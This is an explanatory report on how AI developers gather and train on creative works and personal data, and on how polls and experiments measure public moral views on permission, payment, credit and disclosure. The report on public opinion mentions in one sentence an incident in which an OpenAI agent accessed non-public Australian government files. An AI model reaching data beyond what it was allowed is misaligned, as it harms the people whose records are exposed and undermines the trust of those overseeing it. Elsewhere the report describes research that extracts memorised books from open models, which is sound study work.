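# How public moral views on AI data use constrain AI development

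## How AI companies use data and what the public judges

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic build it through a process called AI training. They adjust the internal numbers of a program, called a model, using very large collections of existing material until the program can produce similar material. People outside these companies made most of that material. Some were professional novelists, reporters or photographers, and a great many were ordinary website users who were not thinking about AI when they posted. Few agreed to this use of their work or received anything for it.

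Training AI systems on people's work without permission has led to dozens of lawsuits in the United States and to new laws or proposals in many countries. In opinion polls, many people say that AI companies should ask permission, pay, and disclose whose work they used. The companies reply that nobody could license material on the scale that the best systems need. Writers and artists fear that systems trained on their work without a license will flood their markets with imitations.

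### From a book or web page to a model

Developers first collect material, usually with a web crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies. Many do not need to crawl the web themselves, because the organisation Common Crawl gives away an archive of more than 250 billion pages gathered over 17 years. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), scraped collections made up 82 per cent of the training mix, by weight, of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Developers often describe such material as "publicly available", which means only that it is on the internet. The Pile, a well-known collection, combines Wikipedia, which anyone may reuse under a free licence, with Books3, a set of 196,640 books from a pirate file-sharing source.

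AI companies license some of their training data. *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, a survey by the US advocacy group Public Knowledge, puts OpenAI's deal with the newspaper owner News Corp at $250 million over five years, and Google's deal with the discussion site Reddit at $60 million a year. Google pays Reddit for posts that Reddit's users wrote. Companies also train on what their customers type. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out.

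Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tried several of these routes to get books. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), a co-founder downloaded Books3 in early 2021, then took at least five million pirated books from Library Genesis, a "shadow library". The company took at least two million more from another shadow library in 2022. In 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project. He wrote to major publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and bought millions of printed books instead, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan* (Price, 2026) quotes an internal planning document on the scheme, which it takes from a Washington Post article: "We don't want it to be known that we are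 working on this."

Before training, developers filter out pornography, mislabelled pictures and poor writing, often on a huge scale. The makers of one image collection discarded 90 per cent of 50 billion captioned pictures. Developers also delete duplicates, remove stray text such as "next" buttons, and give extra weight to sources they value. Cleaning sometimes removes the author's name and the copyright notice too, because the software classes them as repetitive clutter. This makes it harder to credit authors later.

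Training a model on a book involves copying it many times. Anthropic's engineers copied each selected book from the company's library into a training set, made a cleaned version, and converted that into tokens, the numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. They then copied the tokenised version repeatedly during training.

To train a model on text, software feeds it passages and has it predict each token from the ones before. The Copyright Office illustrates this with a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". After "There are few", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then adjusts the model's numerical parameters slightly so that "people" becomes more likely next time. Repeating this over trillions of tokens gives the model a general command of language and a great deal of factual knowledge. A shorter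 stage, fine-tuning, then teaches it to follow instructions or do a particular job.

### Why a model cannot list its sources, and why it sometimes repeats them

A finished model is a file of numbers, often billions of them, and each training text has shifted many of those numbers slightly. The file doesn't record which texts shaped which numbers. When a chatbot shows links beside its answer, it has usually found those pages through a live search while answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, so readers can't tell from the links what the model was trained on.

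In principle, a researcher could find out how much one text mattered by training the model again without it. But both retraining and the standard mathematical shortcut, influence functions, take far too much computation when the collection runs to trillions of tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) instead searches the entire training collection of an open model, 3.2 billion documents in one case, for long passages that match an answer word for word, and returns them in about four and a half seconds. A match proves that the passage was in the collection but not, as Liu and colleagues warn, that the document caused the answer. The search also works only for someone who holds the full collection. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a similar compromise for a model called Steerling, looking up training texts that resemble the answer in meaning.

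These substitutes disagree with one another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve tracing methods on seven models and five tasks. The methods agreed moderately on which training texts mattered when they used the same kind of evidence, and little when they used different kinds. A scheme that paid writers according to their influence on each answer would therefore pay different people depending on the method it adopted. Publishing a list of what went into the collection is much easier, because the developer had the files.

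Sometimes, though, the source is obvious from the output. Models memorise part of what they train on, for reasons that researchers only partly understand; duplicates in the collection and a larger model both make it more likely. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, in which the text is stored in some form in the model's weights, from extraction, in which the model produces it. Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, before they call it extraction. Even if a model gave every correct next token a 90 per cent chance, it would produce a particular run of 50 only about once in 200 attempts (0.9 to the power of 50 is roughly 0.005), so a long exact match is rarely luck.

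*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports how much of 200 books from Books3 had been memorised by 14 models that anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely, and the researchers extracted a near-perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel by giving the model its first few words.

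Ordinary users are much less likely to see a model recite its training data than people who try to extract it. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) prompted three fully open models with either the opening of a real training document, the usual way to force recitation, or everyday sentences that were not in the training data. The document openings produced between 4 and 57 times as much near-verbatim training text. With no prompt at all, the models often repeated as much as they did with document openings, but most of that was boilerplate such as software licences and templates. Commercial chatbots also add filters, and the writers who sued Anthropic did not allege that Claude had ever given a user a copy of their books.

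### Four judgements, and one novelist

People who react to how AI companies use data may be judging any of four things: whether a company must ask before it trains on someone's work (permission), whether it owes that person money (payment), whether it should name them (credit), and whether it should publish what it trained on so that others can check (disclosure). Campaigners often combine the first three in the slogan "consent, credit and compensation", which Monica Boța-Moisin coined in 2017 to defend the cultural property of Indigenous peoples. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 writers, artists and programmers and found the role of these three less straightforward than the slogan implies.

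The case of Andrea Bartz, one of the writers who sued Anthropic, shows that a company can meet one demand without meeting another. Anthropic took two of her novels, *The Herd* and *The Lost Night*, from pirate libraries, and later bought and scanned printed copies of those and two others. *We Were Never Here* is the clearer example because the court lists it only among the scanned books. Anthropic paid for that copy, but if it was second-hand, Bartz would have earned nothing from the sale.

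Four people hearing this story might each want something different. A librarian might mind only that nobody asked Bartz, and would not object if she had agreed to let the company use her book for free. A songwriter might think any company should be free to train on any book if it pays, because US law already lets singers record someone else's published song without consent for a set fee. A young poet in Bartz's position might want only her name attached, not a veto or payment. Kyi and colleagues cite research in which creative workers gave up money in exchange for attribution. Most countries protect an author's right to be named, but the United States has no general right of that kind. A reporter might have no settled view on whether the scanning was wrong, but want to know which books Anthropic used. The judge complained that Anthropic had resisted putting on record which copies it had trained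 on, and held the missing information against the company.

People can hold several of these views at once, and some of the views support each other in practice. In *Protect creators' rights*, a 2026 petition to the UK Parliament, Phelan asks for disclosure detailed enough that creators can identify their own work, negotiate licences and collect fees. Phelan wants disclosure as a means to payment, while the reporter wants only disclosure. Answers to a poll asking whether companies should "get permission and pay" would not separate the librarian's view from the songwriter's, although the two would vote for different laws.

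### Works by people and data about people

The same judgements mean something different for personal data than for creative works. Copyright law, the main law for creative works, gives the owner of a novel, song or photograph control over copying, with exceptions. The owner is often a publisher or employer rather than the person who made the work. Privacy law is the main law for personal data, which is information that relates to an identifiable person, such as a face, an address or a medical question typed into a chatbot. A novelist may want credit for a book, but someone who asked a chatbot a medical question would not want her name attached to it.

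Privacy law does not always require permission either. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, consent is only one of six lawful grounds for using personal data, so a company that can rely on another ground need not ask. Much of what crawlers collect falls under both copyright and privacy law. For example, the photographer usually owns the copyright in a wedding photograph, but the photograph also contains the guests' personal data. People answering survey questions about "data" often have to guess which situation is meant.

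### The legal options

Many countries handle AI training on copyrighted works through a text and data mining exception, a clause in copyright law that lets others copy works for computer analysis without permission. The options below differ mainly in how broad that clause is and what comes with it.

| Option | What the developer may do | What a novelist can do | Judgement it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
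| Full exception | Train on any work without asking or paying | Nothing about training; she can still sue if an output copies her book | None |
| Opt-out rule | Train on any work unless its owner has formally objected | Register an objection | Permission, with silence counted as a yes |
| Permission rule (opt-in) | Train only on works whose owners have agreed | Refuse, or name a price | Permission, and payment by bargaining |
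| Collective licence | Train on many owners' works for one fee | Take a share from the body that sells the licence | Payment |
| Disclosure rule | Train as the other rules allow, and publish what it used | Look for her book | Disclosure |

None of the five guarantees credit. They also combine: a country can pair a disclosure rule with any of the others.

The United States relies instead on fair use, which lets courts allow some copying without permission after weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the judge found that training on Bartz's books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated books was not, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case.

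An opt-out rule lets developers use a work unless its owner objects, while a permission rule requires the owner's agreement first. The difference is large in practice because most owners never do anything. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out rule as a compromise but insists that any balance involves a trade-off, since easier access for developers means less direct benefit for owners. Biga also concedes that an opt-out works only if owners have a standard, machine-readable way to object.

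Many websites use robots.txt, a file that lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. Public Knowledge reports that more than 88 per cent of the top US news outlets were blocking AI crawlers by January 2025, but that developers do not always respect the signals. Only whoever controls a site can set its robots.txt file, so it does little for a novelist whose book is already in a pirate library. Cloudflare, a network company that handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, has begun to block AI crawlers by default unless they have permission or pay. This gives its clients something close to a permission rule without a change in the law.

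### Moral intuition and the two questions

Few members of the public have compared these options. Pollsters mostly collect moral intuitions, which are quick judgements that something is right or wrong, made before working out reasons or knowing the law. Professionals in the dispute rely on more developed arguments. *Unlocking Fair Use in the Generative AI Supply Chain* (Mahuli and Biega, 2024) traces the creators' case to John Locke's idea that people have a right to the fruits of their labour, and OpenAI's case to the idea that copyright exists to serve the public welfare. Someone who hears that a company cut up a novel and used it to train an AI model will usually have an opinion before hearing either argument. That opinion may be about the secrecy, the money or the failure to ask permission, and it may not change if they learn that a judge ruled the training lawful.

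These views raise the questions of whether they predict the rules governments later make and how much latitude they leave AI developers. Latitude here means the range of data practices a developer can still follow without a legal ban, a ruinous cost or a political reversal.

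## Reading polls on permission, payment and credit

Pollsters have asked the public about permission, payment and credit since early 2024, mostly in the United States, Britain and Australia. Nearly all of their polls found more people siding with creators than with AI companies. The creators' lead in those polls ranges from 24 to 69 points, while one British poll found the companies ahead. Differences between countries and years may explain part of this spread, but differences in the questions explain more of it.

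### The first American polls

In May 2024 the polling company YouGov asked 12,876 US adults whether AI developers should be free to train on "the open internet, which includes large amounts of copyrighted data". YouGov's *Do you think that AI companies should or should not be allowed* (2024) reports that 44 per cent said companies should not be allowed to, 20 per cent said they should, and 36 per cent chose neither. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than two to one but fell short of a majority, so a campaigner could cite the ratio and a company could say that most Americans had not objected, both without misstating the result.

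YouGov offered a choice between letting companies train and stopping them, with no option for "yes, if they ask" or "yes, if they pay". The librarian in the Bartz example would probably have said "should not", as would someone who wanted no AI training at all, and the songwriter could have chosen either answer. So the 44 per cent probably combines quite different views.

YouGov also asked "How often do you think AI companies have permission to use this content". Twenty-eight per cent said rarely or never, 22 per cent said always or usually, and the other half were somewhere in between or unsure. The question is factual, and many people evidently didn't know the answer. YouGov's write-up changes the meaning slightly by describing how often companies "ask permission". Google's deal with Reddit gave Google permission to use posts, though nobody asked the people who wrote them. In a third question,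 YouGov asked respondents to predict who would win the copyright lawsuits "regardless of your own opinion", and 40 per cent picked the copyright owners against 18 per cent for the AI companies. These answers are forecasts and shouldn't be counted as support for either side.

Pew Research Center's *Many Americans think generative AI programs should credit the sources they rely on* (2024) reports a survey of 10,133 US adults conducted from 7 to 11 February 2024. Fifty-four per cent said that programs like ChatGPT need to credit the sources they rely on to produce their responses, 14 per cent said they don't, and about a third were not sure.

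Pew then described seven things a program might produce. When the program gave information that matched a journalist's words almost exactly, 75 per cent wanted credit, 6 per cent did not, and the unsure share fell to 19 per cent. The share wanting credit was 67 per cent for pictures in the style of a living artist or text in the style of a living author, and 65 per cent for text in the style of an author who had died many years ago. Even for a summary of facts about the US population, 60 per cent wanted credit.

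Those answers look more like the rule schoolchildren learn about citing sources than like copyright law, which protects neither facts nor a general style. The question also doesn't define "rely on". Links to pages that a chatbot found in a live search might satisfy many of the 54 per cent, although they don't show what the chatbot was trained on. A developer could therefore satisfy much of the public on credit by adding links, while giving nothing to the novelists whose work is in its training data.

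### Concern in 2025 and 2026

Later pollsters have often asked how worried people are instead of what the rules should be. The US survey firm Verasight questioned 1,509 adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025. Its *People worry about ethics in AI training data* reports that 77 per cent were concerned about the "ethical sourcing of AI training data", 12 per cent were not, and 10 per cent were unfamiliar with the topic.

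The 77 per cent combines people who were extremely concerned (25 per cent), very concerned (23 per cent) and somewhat concerned (29 per cent). The only other opinion respondents could choose was "not at all concerned", so anyone with slight unease was counted in the 77 per cent. The top two answers alone total 48 per cent. Verasight also left respondents to decide what "ethical sourcing" meant, so one might have had pirated books in mind and another photographs of their children. The poll is decent evidence that most Americans feel some discomfort about where the data comes from, but a legislator couldn't use it to decide which rule would relieve that discomfort.

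Australian figures show that a concern score means little by itself. In January 2026 Talbot Mills Research surveyed 2,010 Australian adults for the organisation SafeAI.org.au about 17 possible worries about AI. Its *Consolidated findings* (2026) puts concern about "copyright issues stemming from the training that AI models require" at 72 per cent, the same as concern about students cheating on assessments. Every item scored at least 66 per cent, the figure for AI increasing inequality, and misinformation, among the most worrying, scored 84.

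YouGov's *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to 'scrape' content* (2024) surveyed 5,406 adults in Britain in October 2024 about the work of publishers and artists. YouGov asked 9,816 adults the same question, under the same title, in March 2026. None of the five answers gained or lost more than four points over the nearly 17 months between the polls. Samples of this size can detect a change of three or four points, so opinion may have shifted slightly, but the public's overall view stayed the same.

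Pollsters asking about personal data have mostly measured worry about privacy and have not asked about AI training. Talbot Mills found that 87 per cent of Australians called digital privacy important, the highest score of ten issues, ahead of employment and misinformation. In the United States, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), for the climate coalition America Is All In, found that 50 points more people expected AI to harm "your data privacy" than to help it. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that worries centred on privacy and trust, but that half of Britons use AI every week, so people can feel strongly about privacy and still use AI.

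Talbot Mills's June 2026 focus groups on employers using AI to monitor staff give some idea of what a permission rule would mean for personal data. Participants thought consent was necessary but not enough, because a worker who agrees in order to keep a job has not chosen freely. "There's consent, and then there's, you know, consent," one said. Most also wanted some practices, such as recording sound in people's homes, to be off limits even with signed consent. A novelist who refuses a licence loses a fee, but an employee who refuses monitoring may lose the job, so a poll showing support for asking permission in one case can't be applied to the other.

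### Two industry polls with opposite headlines

Two polls from 2026, each commissioned by a body with a stake in the answer, seem to contradict each other. The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA), which represents record labels, reported a survey by RedBridge Group in *Four in five Australians say don't change copyright laws for big tech*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, reported one by Freshwater Strategy in *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026).

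| | RedBridge for ARIA | Freshwater for CCIA |
|---|---|---|
| Country and date | Australia, 8–10 October 2026 | United Kingdom, published 9 February 2026 |
| Proposal, as the sponsor describes it | Keep the rule that AI companies need permission to use Australian creative work, even if some of them "chose not to train their models in Australia" | Let AI models learn from "publicly available online content", with websites, blogs, news articles, forums and images as the examples |
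| Result | 78 per cent would keep it, 9 per cent would change the law | Supporters lead opponents by 14 points |
| Starting point | A permission rule that already exists | No existing rule mentioned |
| Cost mentioned | Some AI companies might train elsewhere | None |
| Who stands to gain | Creators | AI models, and by implication their users |

The majority answer in the Australian poll was to leave the law unchanged. Many people who have never thought about a law will prefer keeping it to changing it, particularly if the change would take something away from someone. The British wording doesn't mention anyone losing a right. It also lists blogs and forums, which people mostly write unpaid, and leaves out novels and songs. "Learn" is a gentler verb than "use", since everyone learns from what they read. A respondent could sincerely support both CCIA's proposal and ARIA's, picturing a chatbot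 that reads the news in the first case and one that copies a favourite band in the second.

ARIA's wording includes an argument against its own side, the risk that companies will train elsewhere, which counts in its favour. But that risk may not have mattered much to most respondents, because only 33 per cent supported AI companies training models in Australia in the first place. The answers from these supporters, a subgroup of about 500 people, are more informative because they had something to lose. Of them, 71 per cent would still keep the permission requirement. A tougher test would have been to ask about more expensive or weaker AI tools, which ARIA's announcement does not mention.

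RedBridge tried other arguments too, and the answers hardly varied. When the question included no downside, 74 per cent said creators should have the right to decide whether companies train on their work, and 78 per cent said a company citing national security should still need permission. Australians may have weighed each argument and rejected it, as ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, concluded. They may also have been answering each question according to whether they trust AI companies. The survey followed news that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public Australian government files, and 68 per cent said the incident had made them trust AI companies less.

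CCIA's headline figure has a different weakness. It is a net figure, supporters minus opponents, so it does not show how many people had no opinion. If every voter took a side, a lead of 14 points would mean a majority for reform, with 57 per cent in favour and 43 per cent against. If 36 per cent took neither side, as in YouGov's American poll, the same lead would mean 39 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against, which is not a majority.

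It also helps to check which group a percentage describes. Freshwater Strategy (2026) says that a majority of voters worry about being at a disadvantage if AI tools were no longer available. CCIA's announcement gives the figure as 69 per cent of AI users, who make up 68 per cent of voters, so the worried users are about 47 per cent of all voters. The majority claim is true only if enough people who don't use AI share the worry.

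A third commissioned poll helps to reconcile the other two. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, a publisher that owns much copyrighted material, hired YouGov to question 2,221 adults. InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results* reports that 67 per cent backed making companies pay for what they have used from content creators and 9 per cent did not. The publisher called this overwhelming support in *Public back firms paying for content to train AI models*. A British voter could consistently agree with the publisher that companies should pay and with CCIA that they should be allowed to train. That is the songwriter's position, and a collective licence would satisfy it. Neither sponsor had a reason to ask whether people held both views.

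### Polls that include the arguments

Some pollsters test whether people still support a policy after hearing the case against it. CSAIP, a US group that works on economic policy for AI, and Blue Rose Research ran a survey of 56,000 people covering 79 policies. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) explains that respondents read a very short argument for a policy and another against it, then had to support or oppose it, with no undecided option. CSAIP reports net support after the arguments.

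Sixty-one of the 79 policies still had more supporters than opponents, and 48 of them led by 15 points or more. The list includes "data dividends", which generally means paying the public a share of what companies earn from their data, though CSAIP's article focuses mostly on job retraining, the safety net and taxes on companies and the wealthy. Because most of the policies had more supporters than opponents, a lead alone would mean little for a data dividend or any other idea on the list. CSAIP makes the same point by saying that all popularity is relative, which is a good reason to test a copyright proposal alongside unrelated ones.

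When a poll forces a choice, people with no opinion have to guess, and their guesses count as much as other people's firm views. The result also depends on whether the arguments respondents see are sound. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that is often sceptical of technology regulation, criticises an earlier Blue Rose report on this ground. Blue Rose had shown respondents a campaign advertisement which said that "AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of our jobs" within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. ITIF was criticising an advertisement test, not the CSAIP survey, but both kinds of poll need arguments that are true as well as balanced.

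Talbot Mills gave people more time with the arguments by running focus groups, in which a moderator explains the options and people discuss them. In May 2026 it presented several payment schemes to six groups in Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. The most popular was a capped fee, modelled on radio, that a central body would share among artists. All six groups saw it as a fair compromise, and several participants brought up Spotify unprompted. In further groups that June, people also wanted creators to get paid but were less sure how payment would work. One asked whether each creator would get "like, one cent" if a model had hundreds of thousands of sources.

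Talbot Mills concluded that people were open to a workable compromise and were not defending the current copyright system, yet five months later 78 per cent of RedBridge's respondents said they would keep the permission requirement. Both findings can be right, because RedBridge, as ARIA describes the poll, asked people whether to keep the law or change it, while the focus groups had a payment scheme to consider. Under a radio-style capped fee, owners usually give up the right to refuse in exchange for payment, though the participants may not have realised this. Even so, the groups showed no particular appetite for softening copyright to attract investment, which is the trade RedBridge tested.

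Focus groups can show how people reason, but not how many Australians agree. In its summary, Talbot Mills bases its claim of "majority support for a fair deal" for creators on these discussions. Only 34 people took part in the May groups' ranking exercise. The finding that 72 per cent were concerned about copyright came from a proper national sample, but those respondents were not choosing a payment scheme.

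Americans also seem to like payment schemes that have nothing to do with authorship. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026) reports a Verasight poll from June 2026 in which nearly seven in ten supported making AI firms hand half their stock to a public fund. Support was 64 per cent when Verasight told respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders backed the idea. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults could tick any of seven policy ideas. The most popular, ticked by 39.9 per cent, was a tax on AI companies and data centres that would fund a dividend for everyone. These are different policies, so the gap between 40 and nearly 70 per cent isn't purely an effect of format, but agreeing to a single proposal takes less enthusiasm than picking one from a list.

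### How much of a result is chance

A poll's margin of error measures how far its result might be from the truth purely because of who happened to be in the sample. For a simple random sample, the margin at the usual 95 per cent level is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of people. About 95 of every 100 samples drawn this way would give a result within that distance of the true figure.

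RedBridge's headline figure is 78%, from a sample of 1,524. Its 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 1,524) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points.

This margin is slightly too small, because pollsters weight their samples. If too few young men answer, each one who did counts for more, which makes the poll's estimates less precise, as if the sample were smaller. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage (March 2026)* (2026) gives a fuller formula, in which each person's answer affects the margin according to their weight. A simpler correction uses the design effect, the number by which weighting multiplies the variance. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.68 for a survey of 1,330 US adults, so that survey was about as precise as a simple random sample of 790.

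ARIA gives the margin of error for RedBridge's whole poll as 3.3 points. Pollsters normally quote the margin for a 50 per cent result, where it is widest, and the simple formula gives 2.5 points there. The square of 3.3/2.5 implies a design effect of about 1.7, close to Annenberg's. For the 78 per cent result, the simple formula gives 2.1 points, and multiplying by √1.7 raises the margin to about 2.7. If sampling were the only source of error, the true figure would probably lie between 75 and 81 per cent.

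Some published margins don't allow for weighting. Verasight quotes 3.1 points for both its 2025 poll of 1,509 people and its 2026 poll of 1,000, but the simple formula already gives 3.1 for 1,000 people with no correction for weighting. The formula also assumes that the pollster picked people at random. Pew does this by drawing home addresses and inviting the people who live there. RedBridge used online panels, and many such panels consist of people who signed up to answer surveys, which makes the margin only a rough guide.

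The effect of wording can be ten times as large. In the January 2026 survey, Talbot Mills asked Australians to choose between strict, balanced and minimal rules for AI, and 36 per cent chose strict. When it removed the middle option, 69 per cent chose strict, an increase of 33 points. Most people who preferred balanced rules evidently leaned towards strict ones. Neither figure is wrong, but a headline writer could choose whichever suited the story.

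Blue Rose Research (2026) asked Americans in two ways whether they were optimistic about AI. One wording produced 18 per cent optimists, 39 per cent pessimists and 43 per cent in neither camp. The other produced 44, 41 and 15 per cent. Pew's figure rose 21 points, from 54 to 75 per cent, when the question changed from AI programs in general to a program that repeated a journalist almost word for word. Pew surveyed 10,133 people, so the sampling error on either figure is about one point before weighting.

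When Epoch AI (2026) launched a monthly tracker, it replaced "past week" with "past 7 days" in its questions, among other edits, and warned that changes in wording might affect how people reported their use. RedBridge's and Freshwater's polls differ much more, because they covered different countries and described their proposals in almost entirely different words. A larger sample would not remove these differences. CSAIP's 56,000 respondents would bring the margin of error below half a point on any question they all answered, but that would not correct a slanted question.

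### People who take neither side

The share of people who give no clear answer varies widely between polls, and headlines often omit it. The table includes it, and the last column shows the result if a sponsor reports only the people who took a side.

| Poll | Position | For | Against | Neither | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, May 2024 | Companies should not be allowed to train on the open internet | 44% | 20% | 36% | 69% |
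| Pew Research Center, US, February 2024 | AI programs need to credit their sources | 54% | 14% | 32% | 79% |
| YouGov for Cambridge University Press & Assessment, UK | Companies should pay for content they used | 67% | 9% | 24% | 88% |
| RedBridge for ARIA, Australia, October 2026 | Keep the permission requirement | 78% | 9% | 13% | 90% |

In every row, most people with a view side with the creators. The "against" column is remarkably low, at 9 per cent in the two most recent or most specific questions. The most reliable finding in these polls is probably that few people, when asked, will defend companies using creators' work without permission or payment. Support for creators varies much more, because it depends on how many undecided people the question draws to their side.

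Many of these people have never heard of the issue, so they are not necessarily indifferent to it. In Talbot Mills's June 2026 groups, at least half of each group knew that companies train AI on creative work without permission or payment, so up to half may not have known. Participants found the legal position hardest to follow, particularly the idea that a company could train overseas on Australian work and owe nothing. An undecided voter who knows little about the issue could change their view a lot after one news story or an advertising campaign by either side.

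### Checking a new poll

A reader who meets a new poll on AI and creators' work can go through it in five steps.

1. Find out who paid, and look for results that they left out of the headline. Sponsors rarely need to invent figures when they can choose among them. ITIF complained that Blue Rose gave prominence to the 69 per cent who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and buried the near-even split between optimists and pessimists.

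2. Find out who answered. CCIA's *UK AI Ecosystem Poll Shows The Importance Of Copyright And AI Regulation* (2025) reports that 99 per cent said AI development relies on mining publicly available data, but the 500 respondents all worked in or around the UK's AI sector. Consultations are worse still as a guide to the public, since anyone can respond. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* treated a 3 per cent share of consultation responses as the view of the public, and Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI* notes that over 3,000 of the submissions used template letters.

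3. Identify the default. Ask what the law would be if the respondent's answer changed nothing, and whether the question mentioned it. Then try turning the question round. "Should companies be free to use a song unless the singer objects?" and "Should companies need the singer's agreement?" describe an opt-out rule and a permission rule, and a person who hears only one of them may say yes to either.

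4. Look for a trade-off that would hurt. The cost needs to fall on the respondent, as a higher subscription price would, or on something the respondent values. If the question has no cost in it, the result shows what people would like and not what they would accept.

5. Add up the percentages. If they come to much less than 100, the remainder is the undecided share. If the announcement gives only a net figure, or the pollster allowed no "not sure", treat the size of the lead with suspicion.

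Hot Air's *Overwhelming Majority of Trump Voters Back AI Guardrails* (2025) reports a poll from the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of groups representing musicians, actors, journalists and other creators. In it, 87 per cent of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 agreed that developers should get permission before using creative works "to train for-profit AI models". The sponsor has an obvious interest in the result, and the sample is suitable only for learning about Trump voters. People also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, particularly one that contrasts writers and artists with a "for-profit" user. As Hot Air describes it, the statement mentions no downside to requiring permission, and the 87 per cent also covers agreement that "effective guardrails" are needed, which is a separate claim and even easier to support.

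In YouGov's poll a year earlier, 48 per cent of Republicans opposed training on the open internet. That question had no sponsor with a stake in the result and let people choose neither side. Republicans and Trump voters are not quite the same group, and the two questions differ, but the gap between 48 and 87 per cent is too large to plausibly be sampling error. One could reasonably conclude that these voters would put up little resistance to a permission rule if a politician proposed it. After another poll in March 2026, the coalition went further and told Semafor that this was "a vote-moving issue" (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). Agreement with a statement is weak evidence for that, since a voter can agree with dozens of statements without choosing a candidate because of any of them.

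## Finding out why people object to AI training

Someone who tells a pollster that AI companies should need permission may simply dislike machines that make art. A poll can't easily separate that reason from others, but experiments can, at least in part. A researcher randomly assigns people to groups, treats the groups alike except in one respect, and compares their answers. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, that one difference in treatment is the likely cause.

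### Telling people how an image model learns

In early 2025, the auction house Christie's sold a collection of AI-generated art in New York for more than $700,000, and more than 6,000 artists protested that the models behind it had trained on copyrighted images without consent. *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, a Scientific American article by Ionela Bara, who studies the psychology of art at ETH Zurich, opens with that sale and describes three experiments with 100 people each.

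For the first, Bara's team used DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, to make 20 landscapes and 20 portraits in the manner of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half of the participants saw only the pictures. The other half also read a short text explaining that the program learns from a large dataset of art images and their descriptions, "such as the artist's name", and then makes new images from prompts that can name an artist or a style. Participants rated how morally acceptable it was to use AI to produce such art, to earn money or prestige from it, and to call it conventional art. They also rated how much they liked the pictures.

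People who had read the text found the pictures less morally acceptable, especially when someone would gain money or acclaim from them. The text didn't mention permission, payment or copyright, so readers came up with the objection themselves. Simply learning that AI made the pictures can't explain the result, because the rating questions mentioned AI to both groups. Learning this does change how people appreciate a picture, according to the review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*.

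The text described training and prompting together, so it is harder to say which part affected the ratings. Some readers may have objected to the program learning from other people's paintings. Others may have realised for the first time that making such a picture takes one typed sentence, and objected to anyone getting rich or famous for that. The Prindle Institute, a US ethics centre, suggests a way to connect the two objections. It says the usual complaint is about free riding, where developers use artists' images without compensation and so threaten their livelihoods. That would explain why money made the ratings worse. But Sorolla died in 1923 and his paintings are long out of copyright, so readers who had free riding in mind were either thinking of artists in general or didn't know that Sorolla was dead.

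Accounts of the experiment also conflict on whether the pictures lost aesthetic appeal. Bara writes in the magazine that they did not. The abstract of the underlying paper, *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art* (*Cognition*, 2025), reports that both moral acceptability and aesthetic appeal fell. So does a conference abstract by Bara, Ramsey and Cross, *Investigating the Role of AI-Generated Art in Shaping Moral and Aesthetic Judgments*. If participants also liked the pictures less, they may have formed a worse opinion of them overall, and the lower moral ratings could be one result of that. All three accounts agree that moral acceptability fell, but it would be unwise to rely on the claim that only moral judgments changed. The magazine article also doesn't give the size of the change. Because each group had about 50 people, the experiment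 should be repeated on a larger sample before anyone relies on more than the direction of the result.

In the second experiment, the team told participants that some of the AI pictures had been exhibited, sold or praised. This did not clearly raise the moral ratings, although signs of success often make people judge something more kindly. The third experiment tested snap reactions. Participants saw paintings flash up beside labels such as "AI art" and "good" or "bad", and pressed a button quickly if the picture and labels went together. People who link AI art with badness should do better when the task pairs the two, but the researchers found no reliable difference between AI and human art.

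Bara concludes that people learn moral resistance to AI art over time. This can be reconciled with the idea that the polls collect moral intuitions, because the task measured whether "AI art" as a category feels bad, not whether taking someone's work without asking does. A person could be neutral about the category and still react immediately to the taking. The short text may have worked by telling people that there was something to react to.

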